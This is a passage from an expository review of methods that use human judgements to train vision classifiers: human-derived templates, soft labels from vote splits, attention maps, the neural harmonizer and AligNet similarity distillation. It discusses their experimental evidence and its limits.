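| 3 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 250 |
| 100 | 1 in $10^{31}$ | 1 in $10^{19}$ |

Real feature spaces have thousands of dimensions, and nearly every direction in them is almost at right angles to the template. A 30° cone therefore excludes nearly all the weights an unconstrained learner might choose.

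The cone still leaves the learner a good deal of freedom. The part of $w$ at right angles to the template can be up to 58% as long as the part along it, and it can point in any direction in the remaining $n - 1$ dimensions. One standard measure of a learner's flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Epshteyn and DeJong show that a cone, however narrow, reduces the VC dimension of linear classifiers only from $n + 1$ to $n$.

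A second measure, the fat-shattering dimension, also requires the classifier to separate the points by a given margin, and it does fall as the cone narrows. Reversing the labels of two points with a wide margin requires rotating the weights through a large angle, which a narrow cone prevents. This measure better explains why a template might help when there are few photographs. The classifier can still adapt to them, but a coincidence in them, such as a green lawn, can't move it far from what people expect.

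### Results on PASCAL

Vondrick and colleagues tested the constraint on PASCAL VOC 2011 with features from the network trained on ImageNet. The classifier only had to judge what was in a window that already framed an object. The table gives average precision in per cent, averaged over random choices of training photographs.

| | Template alone | One photograph | One, with template | Five photographs | Five, with template |
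|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27.5 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
| Person | 65.6 | 55.2 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Television | 23.8 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Fire hydrant | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Bottle | 6.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

With one photograph, adding the template raised the score for cars from 11.6 to 29.0. But the template from the noise experiment scored 27.5 by itself, so the photograph added only 1.5 points. The photograph also added little for fire hydrants. Combining the two helped more for televisions, where the template scored 23.8 alone, the photograph scored 38.6 alone, and the two together scored 43.1.

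A stricter test compares the combination with the better of its two components. With one photograph, the combination is better by 0.5 to 4.5 points, depending on the category. With five, it gains 5.7 points for cars, 3.6 for people, 2.1 for televisions, 0.6 for bottles and nothing for hydrants. By this measure, the template was more useful for cars with five photographs than with one, probably because a single photograph contributed so little.

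The published table gives no measure of spread, so its smallest differences mean little. Results from training on a single photograph can vary a great deal. In one of Aytar and Zisserman's experiments, detectors trained on one picture of a bicycle had an average precision of 26.9% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The half-point difference for bottles could easily be chance, but the 17-point difference for cars is harder to dismiss.

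Adding four more photographs raised the score more than adding the template did in every category. For cars, the photographs raised it from 11.6 to 37.8, while the template, which took 150,000 judgements of noise, raised it to 29.0. One reviewer called the method "creative but impractical" for this reason. Vondrick and colleagues replied that the judgements were simply necessary to capture human biases, and that orientation constraints had other uses in transferring knowledge between classifiers.

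### Training on one collection and testing on another

A classifier can also go wrong because its training photographs come from too narrow a source. Caltech 101 is an older collection of pictures in 101 categories, and its cars all appear from the side. Vondrick and colleagues trained car classifiers on it and tested them on PASCAL, whose photographs are more varied. With $\theta \approx 0.75$, the template improved average precision at every training-set size, sometimes by more than 5 points. Their earlier account shows results for 1, 5 and 62 car photographs.

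They then trained on PASCAL and tested on Caltech 101. This time the template helped only when there were few training photographs. The reason may be the same as with the cows on grass, where more photographs of the same kind did not help. Sixty side views of cars may not be enough to show whether a car must have two visible wheels, and a template from another source can help with that. With more varied photographs, a classifier can learn more of these distinctions without the template.

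The experiment covered only cars, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about bias in datasets. The template can also be biased towards particular viewpoints. In a longer version of the earlier account, Vondrick and colleagues compared car templates from workers in the United States and Singapore. The American template was biased towards cars facing left or right, and the Singaporean one towards front and back views. A template biased towards side views would presumably do less to correct a collection of side views, though the researchers did not test this.

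### A prior that fades

These results mostly fit the idea that the template acts as a prior, an expectation the learner has before it sees any data. With one photograph, accidental features such as the car's colour look as informative as its shape, and the template makes the learner discount them. Five photographs of different cars in different places already show that colour and background vary, so the template helps less.

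Adding photographs reduces the sampling error in the direction estimated from them, but not the error in the human template. The template helps as long as it is more accurate than that estimate or has different errors. Once neither is true, the template can't improve the classifier and may make it worse.

A hard cone is harmless if the best direction for the weights lies inside it. Otherwise, it holds the weights at its edge no matter how much evidence contradicts it, and the prior fades only if the experimenter widens the cone. In their newsgroup experiments, Epshteyn and DeJong instead used a soft constraint, which the learner could violate for a penalty, and found that the data outweighed it as the sample grew.

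Aytar and Zisserman's experiments follow this pattern over a longer range, with templates from machines. They trained a bicycle detector with the spring penalty, using an existing motorbike detector as the template. The table gives average precision for bicycles seen from the side.

| Bicycle photographs | Without template | With motorbike template | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
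| 5 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 1.3 |

The gains with one and five photographs are close to the 17.4 and 5.7 points gained from the human car template. The features, objects and tasks differ, so the match is partly a coincidence. But a roughly suitable template from a machine can also produce a large gain with one photograph and a smaller one with five, so this pattern is not a sign of anything specifically human.

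An unsuitable template hurts learning. When Aytar and Zisserman used a horse detector as the template for bicycles, the score with one training photograph fell from 26.9 to 6.0. With five, the drop was smaller, from 52.5 to 45.4. A weaker penalty, which acted only on the part of the weights at right angles to the template, avoided the loss. Even a suitable template can lower the score once there are enough photographs. A general detector for four-legged animals greatly improved horse detection with a few photographs, but with fifty it lowered the score from 47.1 to 45.4.

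### Was it the human part that helped?

Vondrick and colleagues did not train a third classifier with an equally strict constraint around a template from a non-human source, so their results don't show that the useful information had to come from people.

A random direction would be too weak a comparison for the human template. In a feature space with 2,500 dimensions, it would typically be within about a degree of a right angle to any useful direction, so restricting the classifier to a 30° cone around it would severely impair performance. A more informative comparison would be a template made by having a trained network sort the same noise pictures into "car" and "not car" and averaging its choices, much as Borji and Lin did with digits. If the network's template helped as much as the human one, the gain would come from knowing roughly what cars look like rather than from a peculiarity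 of human vision.

Nor did the experiment test whether the constraint made the classifier's mistakes more human, which average precision cannot show.

The features stayed fixed, so the template could change how much weight the classifier gave each feature but could not add features that the network lacked. The "one photograph" was in addition to the million or more from which the network had learned its features. Later methods use human judgements to adjust the features themselves, in far more capable networks. Five categories are too few to show which kinds of object benefit, particularly as the gains for bottles were so small.

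No published study appears to have replicated the constrained classifier. Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) came closest in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, where they repeated the noise method for the same five categories. They drew the noise in the input space of an image generator trained on ImageNet, showed people two pictures at a time and asked which looked more like the category. They collected about 4,160 choices per category, compared with 150,000 judgements in the original.

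Peterson and colleagues then used the templates to sort about 500 photographs per category from Flickr. The templates were right 26% of the time, against 20% for guessing, with 62% for cars but only 12% for people. They suggest that the noise method may need at least ten times as many comparisons. With the same number of choices, averages from Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, in which each choice determines the next picture, were right 42% of the time. This supports the claim that human choices can yield a usable template, and offers a way to get one with fewer choices. But Peterson and colleagues did not use either kind of template to constrain a classifier, so the evidence that a human template helps a machine learn from photographs still comes from the original experiments.

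## What do networks learn from human doubt, reaction times and attention?

Researchers who want to change a network's features, and not only the classifier built on them, have to use human judgements to train the network itself. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Human judgements can change the targets, give some images more weight, or add a penalty for relying on the wrong part of an image.

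### Training on split votes

A blurry photograph that most people call a cat and some call a dog usually carries the single label "cat". The training target then gives "cat" a probability of 1 and every other category 0, which researchers call a hard or one-hot label. A soft label spreads the probability over several categories, for example in proportion to people's votes. The usual loss for either kind is cross-entropy,

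$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the target probability for category $c$ and $q_c$ is the network's.

Suppose there are ten categories, and 70% of people call a picture a cat while 30% call it a dog. One network gives "cat" 0.70, "dog" 0.28 and each of the other eight categories 0.0025. Another also gives "cat" 0.70, but gives "truck" 0.28 and "dog" 0.0025. Label smoothing, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes alongside human votes, softens labels without asking anyone. It takes a fixed share of the probability, here 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the categories, so "cat" gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each.

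| Target | Loss for "cat, perhaps a dog" | Loss for "cat, perhaps a truck" |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Label smoothing | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Human votes | 0.63 | 2.05 |

Only the human votes penalise the second network for its odd alternative. They also change how confident a network becomes. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for a category is $q_c - p_c$, so with a one-hot label the network can always reduce its loss by moving closer to certainty. With these votes, the loss is lowest when the network's confidence is 70%.

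*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human votes on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. The researchers paid 2,571 people to sort images into the ten categories and obtained about 51 votes per image. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so people sometimes disagreed, mostly about roughly 30% of them.

The researchers then trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either the votes or the original labels. Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set with unfamiliar members of the same categories, such as zebras for "horse" and ibexes for "deer". Peterson and colleagues concluded that the votes help more as the test images become less familiar. The gain was larger in percentage points on the unfamiliar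 images, but the votes removed only 4% of the errors there, compared with about 6% on the familiar ones.

Cross-entropy improved much more, by 29% on the familiar images and 38% on the unfamiliar ones. Some of this improvement must come from lower confidence, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors and the network is wrong half the time.

The results on perturbed images were also mixed. An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, calculated to raise a network's loss as much as possible. Under a one-step attack, training on votes made five of the eight networks more accurate and two less accurate, and left one unchanged. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 25%. An attack that repeated the calculation many times reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with votes, so the votes gave almost no protection against it, though they slowed the rise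 in loss.

### Does the doubt have to be human?

Softer targets of any kind might have produced these gains. Peterson and colleagues tried several, including one that gave every cat the same soft label, the average of people's votes on all the cats. Training on each image's own votes was better for predicting how people would vote on new images, but had little advantage in predicting the true labels of newly collected photographs. On those photographs, DenseNet had a cross-entropy of 0.50 with hard labels, 0.42 with category averages and 0.40 with each image's own votes. PyramidNet's figures were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.34. Most of the benefit in predicting true labels came from knowing which categories people confuse, which takes ten lists of numbers, one per category, rather than ten thousand, one per image.

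The experiment did not include plain label smoothing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises this study and later ones for never systematically comparing human votes with smoothing, which costs nothing. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) does compare human votes with smoothing on CIFAR-10H, and also with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

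| Training target | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Correlation with human doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All human votes | 86.9 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A network with no calibration error is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. The last column shows whether the network is unsure about the same images as people.

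Human doubt is unnecessary for accuracy, since mixup did better without extra votes, but it seems to matter a good deal for confidence. Label smoothing assigns the same uncertainty to a clear image of a truck and a blurry one that might show a frog, and it made the network's uncertainty less like people's than a simple majority label did.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the votes, giving each image another image's votes. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This result isn't decisive, because most cat images received votes from another category, so the network was learning from wrong labels. A more informative test would swap votes only within a category, such as between two cat images.

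Drawing one person's vote for each image at the start of every pass through the data worked as well as using soft labels from the full split of votes. The slope from one vote is noisy, but its average is the same $q_c - p_c$.

Collecting new votes can also correct mistakes in the old labels, which would improve accuracy even if the network learned nothing from the disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these two effects. They asked 480 people about images of digits, some handwritten and some that a network had generated by blending two digits. They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the majority of the new answers, and on the full distribution of the new answers.

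On the handwritten digits, switching to the new majority label changed accuracy by less than two points and sometimes lowered it. Using the full split of votes added another one to five points. On the blended digits, the new answers changed the leading label for about a third of the images. For images on which people agreed, this correction alone raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and the full split added 4 to 7 more. If the old labels had been compared only with the human votes, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of human doubt.

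The blended digits came with soft labels from an existing network, which allows a direct test of training on a machine's uncertainty. Networks trained on those labels agreed with the human majority on 54% to 56% of the disputed images, compared with 60% to 65% for networks trained on people's votes. Part of the difference arose because the machine's labels often gave the most weight to a different digit from the one most people chose.

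The main benefit was again that the networks' probabilities matched people's more closely. For LeNet, the best of the three networks, the divergence between the two on disputed handwritten digits fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with the full split of people's answers (zero is a perfect match). There was no such gain on digits where people agreed. Pavlovic and colleagues needed only about six answers per image, compared with 51 in CIFAR-10H, so the method may be less expensive than it first appeared.

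How much this matters depends on what the votes represent. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people disagree for good reasons, the split in their votes is the correct target and a single label is a poor approximation to it. This is persuasive for a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, but less so for a tiny photograph of what was certainly a cat. In that case the votes reflect the limits of human eyesight, and a machine might reasonably be more certain.

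### Weighting images by human performance

Votes record which answers people give, but not how hard they found the image. Psychophysics can measure this difficulty. Poltoratski, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) trace the field to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 described it as measuring sensation in relation to its stimulus. An experimenter varies some property of an image, such as how much of a face is visible, and records how people's responses change.

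Two members of that group had already used such measurements to train a face detector. For *Perceptual Annotation* (2014), Scheirer, Anthony and colleagues ran two online tests. In one, 3,250 people saw each picture for a twentieth of a second and judged whether it contained a face. In the other, people picked which of three textured images hid a face that was 70% to 90% covered. The researchers recorded accuracy and reaction time for every image.

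Their recogniser was an SVM, not a deep network. Let $z$ be the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ for a face and $-1$ for anything else. An ordinary SVM charges $1 - z$ for any image with $z$ below 1 and nothing for the rest. Scheirer and colleagues added a human measurement $c$:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1 - z + c & \text{if } z < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z \geq 1 \end{cases}$$

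Suppose two faces both have $z = 0.6$, so each would normally have a loss of 0.4. If 90% of people spotted the first face and 50% spotted the second, the losses become 1.3 and 0.9. If the classifier can't get both right, its total loss is now lower when it misses the face that people also find difficult.

The SVM was more accurate with the weighted loss than with the ordinary one for both sets of annotated images and both kinds of features that the researchers tried. Both versions trained on the same images with the same settings, so the gain came from the added penalties. The researchers' detector also beat the published systems of the time on a standard benchmark.

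The gain may not have come from the human performance data. Only a third of the training images carried an extra penalty, so the new loss also gave errors on those images more weight than errors on the rest. A uniform penalty on the same images might have worked as well. Weights from accuracy and weights from reaction time performed about equally well, which gives some reason to suspect this. Easy images tend to have high accuracy and short reaction times, so if the raw values served as weights, the two measures would have ranked the images in nearly opposite orders. The comparison with an ordinary SVM can't show whether the order matters, but shuffling the weights among the annotated images would test it.

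The formula also needs changing for a deep network, because training follows the slope of the loss, and adding a constant doesn't change that slope. A simple alternative is to multiply each image's cross-entropy by a weight. A weight of 2 turns a loss of 0.5 into 1.0 and doubles the image's influence on the network. But a network large enough to fit every training image can reduce all the losses to almost nothing, whatever the weights. Human votes avoid this problem because they change the target the network is trained to match.

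### Teaching a network where to look

People can also mark the parts of a picture that help them recognise it. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected this information with an online game called ClickMe, described in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category and paints over the parts that are most useful for recognising the object. A network classifies the object from the painted parts alone, and the player earns more points the sooner it is correct. In eight months, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps covering 196,499 images.

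The maps mostly picked out the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles. To check that these parts help people, the researchers hid the rest of each image and asked other people to spot animals at a glance. They reached their best performance with only the most important 6% of the pixels visible.

Linsley and colleagues used the maps to train a network with an attention module, a component that strengthens or weakens features at each place in the image. They added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

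$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_l \left| \frac{R_l}{|R_l|} - \frac{A_l}{|A_l|} \right|$$

$R_l$ is the human map, resized to fit layer $l$ of the network, $A_l$ is the network's attention at that layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its length ensures that only its pattern affects the penalty.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions, the eyes, muzzle, sofa and floor, and the human map is $(3, 4, 0, 0)$. Dividing this map by its length, 5, gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. The network's attention map is scaled the same way. If the network's map is $(4, 3, 0, 0)$ before scaling, the distance between the two scaled maps is 0.28. If it is $(0, 0, 3, 4)$, with all the attention on the sofa and floor, the distance is 1.41. The penalty is the distance multiplied by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 6$, the value that worked best, the penalties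 are 1.7 and 8.5.

As a control, the researchers replaced each map with a rectangle drawn around everything the players had painted. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's first answer was wrong.

| Extra training signal | Trained only on images with maps | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 27.3 |
| Rectangles | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| Human maps | 49.3 | 26.2 |

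The rectangles show roughly where people painted but not which parts they chose. They made the network worse in the smaller experiment and had almost no effect in the larger one, so the gain depended on the details of the maps and not merely on having an attention target. Those details may not have had to come from people, since an accurate outline of the object might have worked too.

The maps helped less when the network had more images, cutting the error by 4.6 points in the smaller experiment and 1.1 in the larger. This may be partly because only about 16% of the images in the larger experiment had maps. But the human car template also became less useful as the number of photographs grew.

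### More accurate networks, less human strategies

Better networks have not always come to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the ClickMe maps to compare 84 networks. For each image, they calculated how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the network's output, then correlated the resulting map with the human one. They scaled the scores so that 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

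DenseNet121 had the best score, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was right 63% of the time. Only half of the networks scored higher than the average of all the human maps, which is little more than a blob in the middle of the picture.

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different test. They showed people between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in an image, gave them about half a second to decide whether it contained an animal, and measured how accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. Networks with higher ImageNet scores tended to have accuracy curves less like people's.

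The trend has since held in a larger comparison. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet and four exceeded it. Agreement with the human maps peaked at about 50%, for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and fell sharply among more accurate ones. Networks also became better at predicting the responses of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then became worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted these responses about as well as a small network from 2019.

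One explanation for the decline is that accurate networks rely on quirks of ImageNet, such as typical backgrounds or printed labels. Another is that they use helpful cues that people can't see. Linsley and colleagues could not link the decline to a particular design choice. Neither size, architecture nor the amount of training data explained which of the more accurate networks stayed closer to the monkey recordings.

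The finding has limits. The same research group created the human maps, chose the measure and developed the proposed remedy. The measure captures only the effect of tiny changes to pixels, so it may miss a network's reliance on a whole region. Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge that accurate networks have become more human by another measure, which compares the mistakes networks and people make. The evidence for a divergence therefore concerns only which parts of an image networks use.

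### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues proposed the "neural harmonizer" to reverse this trend. Like the ClickMe penalty, it adds the distance between a human map and the network's map to the loss, but it uses the map of pixel effects as the network's map, so it needs no attention module. It compares the two maps at several levels of blur. Before each comparison, it puts both on a common scale and drops all values below the average, so the network has to match only the parts that people consider important.

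The blurring reduces the penalty for a near miss. Suppose a strip of four pixels has a human map of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and two networks produce $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. At full resolution, both networks are equally wrong. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives $(0.5, 0)$ for the person and the first network but $(0, 0.5)$ for the second, so only the second is penalised at the coarser resolution.

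Harmonising a vision transformer, a type of network with little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out, raised its agreement with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Two of the other three networks also improved on both measures, while the third, EfficientNetB0, matched the human maps better but gained almost no accuracy.

Higher agreement is unsurprising because the networks were trained on maps of the same kind. The harmonised transformer also behaved more like humans in the animal test, which is more telling because its training had not targeted that test. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks also predict the responses of monkey neurons better. General smoothing would not obviously cause this improvement, so the maps probably contain information about how primates see.

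The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the human maps, because the baseline was the same networks trained without any map penalty. A penalty that discourages attention to the edges of a photograph could improve accuracy even if people had not drawn the maps. Training with the averaged map, a central blob, would show how much of the gain depends on the individual maps.

### Spotting fake faces

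In forensics, *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to distinguish photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. People marked the regions that mattered to their own decisions, and the loss penalised a network when it relied on very different regions.

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), a later study of the method, credits the human maps with the difference between training runs that are identical except for this penalty. This comparison shows that the penalty helps, but not that the maps have to come from humans. Boyd and colleagues had already trained other networks with segmentation masks, which mark regions of the image regardless of what people found important. These networks did not match the ones trained on human maps, and neither did networks trained the ordinary way on seven times as much data.

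As with the cows on grass, more examples of the same fakes probably contain the same accidental clues. Human maps can direct a network away from those clues if people can tell where the real evidence is. That is hard with synthetic faces, which are designed to fool people. But Boyd and colleagues noticed that people also became more accurate at spotting fakes when they had to mark the regions behind their decisions.

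## Can human similarity judgements reorganise a large vision model?

Votes, reaction times and attention maps provide a network with information about individual images. A similarity judgement concerns the relations between images, for example that a lizard has more in common with a duck than with a lettuce. A feature space also contains such relations, because it places some images closer together than others. Where these relations differ from people's judgements, researchers can use the judgements to rearrange the space.

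### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the others, which identifies the other two as the most similar pair without asking for a numerical rating. The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people who judged photographs of 1,854 objects, one photograph per object.

Researchers can give a network the same test using the features from one of its last layers. They compare two images by taking the dot product of the images' features, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the third image is the network's odd one out.

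Guessing matches the human choice a third of the time. The ceiling for THINGS is about 66.7%, because people often disagree with one another. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, matched people 51.2% of the time. ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, matched them 34.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Training on labels rewards a network for separating lizards from ducks and from lettuces, but the loss barely depends on whether the ducks or the lettuces end up nearer the lizards.

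### How a linear transformation changes the choice

Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, the first for how animal-like the object is and the second for how green it is. A green lizard is $(1, 2)$, a white duck is $(1, 0)$ and a lettuce is $(0, 2)$. The lizard and the lettuce have the highest dot product, so the duck is the odd one out.

Now double the first number and halve the second, which is the same as multiplying each list by the matrix

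$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The lizard becomes $(2, 1)$, the duck $(2, 0)$ and the lettuce $(0, 1)$.

| Pair | Dot product before | Dot product after |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and lettuce | 4 | 1 |
| Lizard and duck | 1 | 4 |
| Duck and lettuce | 0 | 0 |

The lettuce is now the odd one out, as most people would presumably say. The network already recorded which objects were animals, and the transformation only gave that feature more weight.

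Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths tried this on real networks in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They kept a network's features and learned only a weight for each, to best reproduce people's similarity judgements.

Fitting to human choices can remove distinctions that a classifier needs. Nothing in the example prevents the fit from giving greenness a weight of zero, which would make the lizard and the duck both $(2, 0)$, so no classifier could tell them apart. Choices among very different objects depend mostly on broad distinctions and give the fit little reason to keep fine ones. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that a transformation fitted only to human choices did not preserve local structure, meaning which images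 are each other's nearest neighbours. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that such transformations make a network worse at other tasks.

The 2023 paper's remedy, gLocal, adds a penalty for disturbing each image's neighbourhood. With this penalty, the transformed features improved learning from a few examples and detecting anomalous images, and they still matched people's judgements much better than the original features did.

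### AligNet, step by step

Muttenthaler and colleagues' method, AligNet, changes a network's own weights, whereas a linear transformation can only reweight and mix the features a network already has. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the method's publication in Nature on 11 November.

The researchers first made a teacher, a model whose judgements other models will learn to copy. They started with SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with their captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. Most THINGS triplets have only one person's answer, so the researchers had no vote shares to use as soft labels. They estimated these labels with a separate statistical model, which gives each object a position in a space of concepts and a measure of how uncertain that position is.

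The network also needs probabilities. For each pair with similarity $s$, it computes $e^s$ and divides by the total for all three pairs. In the example, similarities of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human probabilities $p_k$ and the network's probabilities $q_k$,

$$\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when they match. If 70% of people would pick the lettuce, 20% the duck and 10% the lizard, the divergence is 1.76 with the original features and 0.26 with the transformed ones. It isn't zero because the transformed network is too sure of the lettuce.

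To protect fine distinctions, the researchers penalised the transformation for departing from scaling all features equally, which would leave every choice unchanged. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

In the second step, the researchers used the teacher's transformed features to cluster about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, without using the photographs' labels. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. These probabilities are soft labels for images that no participant in THINGS saw.

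In the last step, distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The loss is the same divergence, with the teacher's probabilities in place of people's, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their starting values. The seven main students included networks trained on ImageNet labels, on captions and on unlabelled images.

This method is indirect. In principle, the THINGS choices could train a student directly, and Muttenthaler and colleagues tried that with two networks. In almost all cases, the student became worse than before at learning ImageNet categories from one example each, and it matched the THINGS choices less well than an AligNet student did. A typical student has 87 million weights, so it can easily overfit 1,854 photographs.

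After AligNet training, the students' features followed human categories more closely. One ImageNet-trained network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after training it placed them close to other animals. Images of the same kind of thing generally moved together, and images from different broad groups, such as animals and furniture, moved apart.

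### Testing broad and fine judgements

THINGS mostly compares unrelated objects, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, on three types of triplet. Broad triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three members of one category, and boundary triplets show two members of one category and one of another. The researchers kept data from 473 people, and five people judged each triplet.

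The largest change was on broad triplets. Before training, the students picked the same image as the majority of people between 35.5% and 57.4% of the time. Afterwards, all seven scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, higher than the 61.9% agreement between people.

Models can beat that figure because the human score compares one person with the majority of the other four, while the model's score compares the model with the majority of all five. Suppose that for every triplet, 70% of people favour one image and 30% favour another. A single person would match the majority of four others about 61% of the time, breaking ties at random, while a model that always chose the favourite would match the majority of five people 84% of the time. The aligned models therefore predict the consensus better than a typical person does, but this doesn't make them better than people at judging similarity, and they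 may still be well short of the best possible score. On THINGS, models have no such advantage because they usually have to match one person's answer.

People also took longer over broad triplets (a median of 3.3 seconds) than over boundary triplets (2.0 seconds). Muttenthaler and colleagues used these times as a rough measure of uncertainty and compared them with how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three choices. On broad triplets, the correlation was between -0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet training and about 0.5 afterwards according to the main text, or close to 0.4 according to the supplement. The training did not use response times, so the improvement is more than a fit to the training data, though the soft labels contained an estimate of human uncertainty.

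### How much of the gain came from people?

The AligNet students learned from both a strong teacher and human judgements, so the teacher alone could have improved them. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, which had not been fitted to human choices. The table gives the seven students' average agreement with the human majority.

| Average agreement (%) | Before | Teacher without human data | AligNet | One person with the rest |
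|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 86.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 89.2 |

The human choices account for about 13 of the 23 points gained on broad triplets, about 3 of 9 on fine triplets, and about 2 of 7 on boundary triplets. One would expect this if THINGS mainly contains information about broad categories. These figures are averages, and individual networks varied considerably. On broad triplets, the unaligned teacher raised one ImageNet-trained network from 36.1% to 56.2% but lowered DINOv2 from 57.4% to 49.4%.

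For some students, distillation did little better than a linear transformation alone. With the transformation fitted to THINGS, the smaller SigLIP network scored 68.2% on broad triplets, compared with 68.5% for AligNet. For ViT-L, the transformation alone gave 41.8%, compared with 68.6% for AligNet. Judging by these scores, SigLIP already had the relevant features, which only had to be reweighted to match human choices, while ViT-L had to acquire many of them from the teacher.

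Muttenthaler and colleagues also looked for pairs of images on which the two kinds of student disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar in meaning the two images were in 200 of these pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned model's similarities and at -0.12 with the unaligned model's. The unaligned model seems to have relied more on superficial differences, such as whether a photograph was in colour. But the researchers had told people to ignore superficial features, which favoured the aligned model, and they had chosen the pairs because the models disagreed so strongly on them.

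### Learning from one example and coping with unfamiliar images

As a practical test, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features with one labelled photograph per category. Vondrick and colleagues faced a similar problem with cars, but here the human information is in the features instead of the decision rule. Across ten datasets and four networks, AligNet training improved 32 of 40 results. DINOv2's accuracy at distinguishing breeds of cats and dogs rose to 2.7 times its original level.

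Human judgements helped the students learn faster, but most of the improvement had other causes. Students of the unaligned teacher did nearly as well, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the gains largely to the teacher and the distillation. The aligned teacher was better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small margin, and the difference was statistically significant.

Training on randomly drawn triplets worked much worse than training on triplets drawn from clusters. Drawing triplets by ImageNet category worked about as well as using clusters. Some of the benefit therefore comes from repeatedly comparing two related images with an unrelated one, regardless of the source of the labels.

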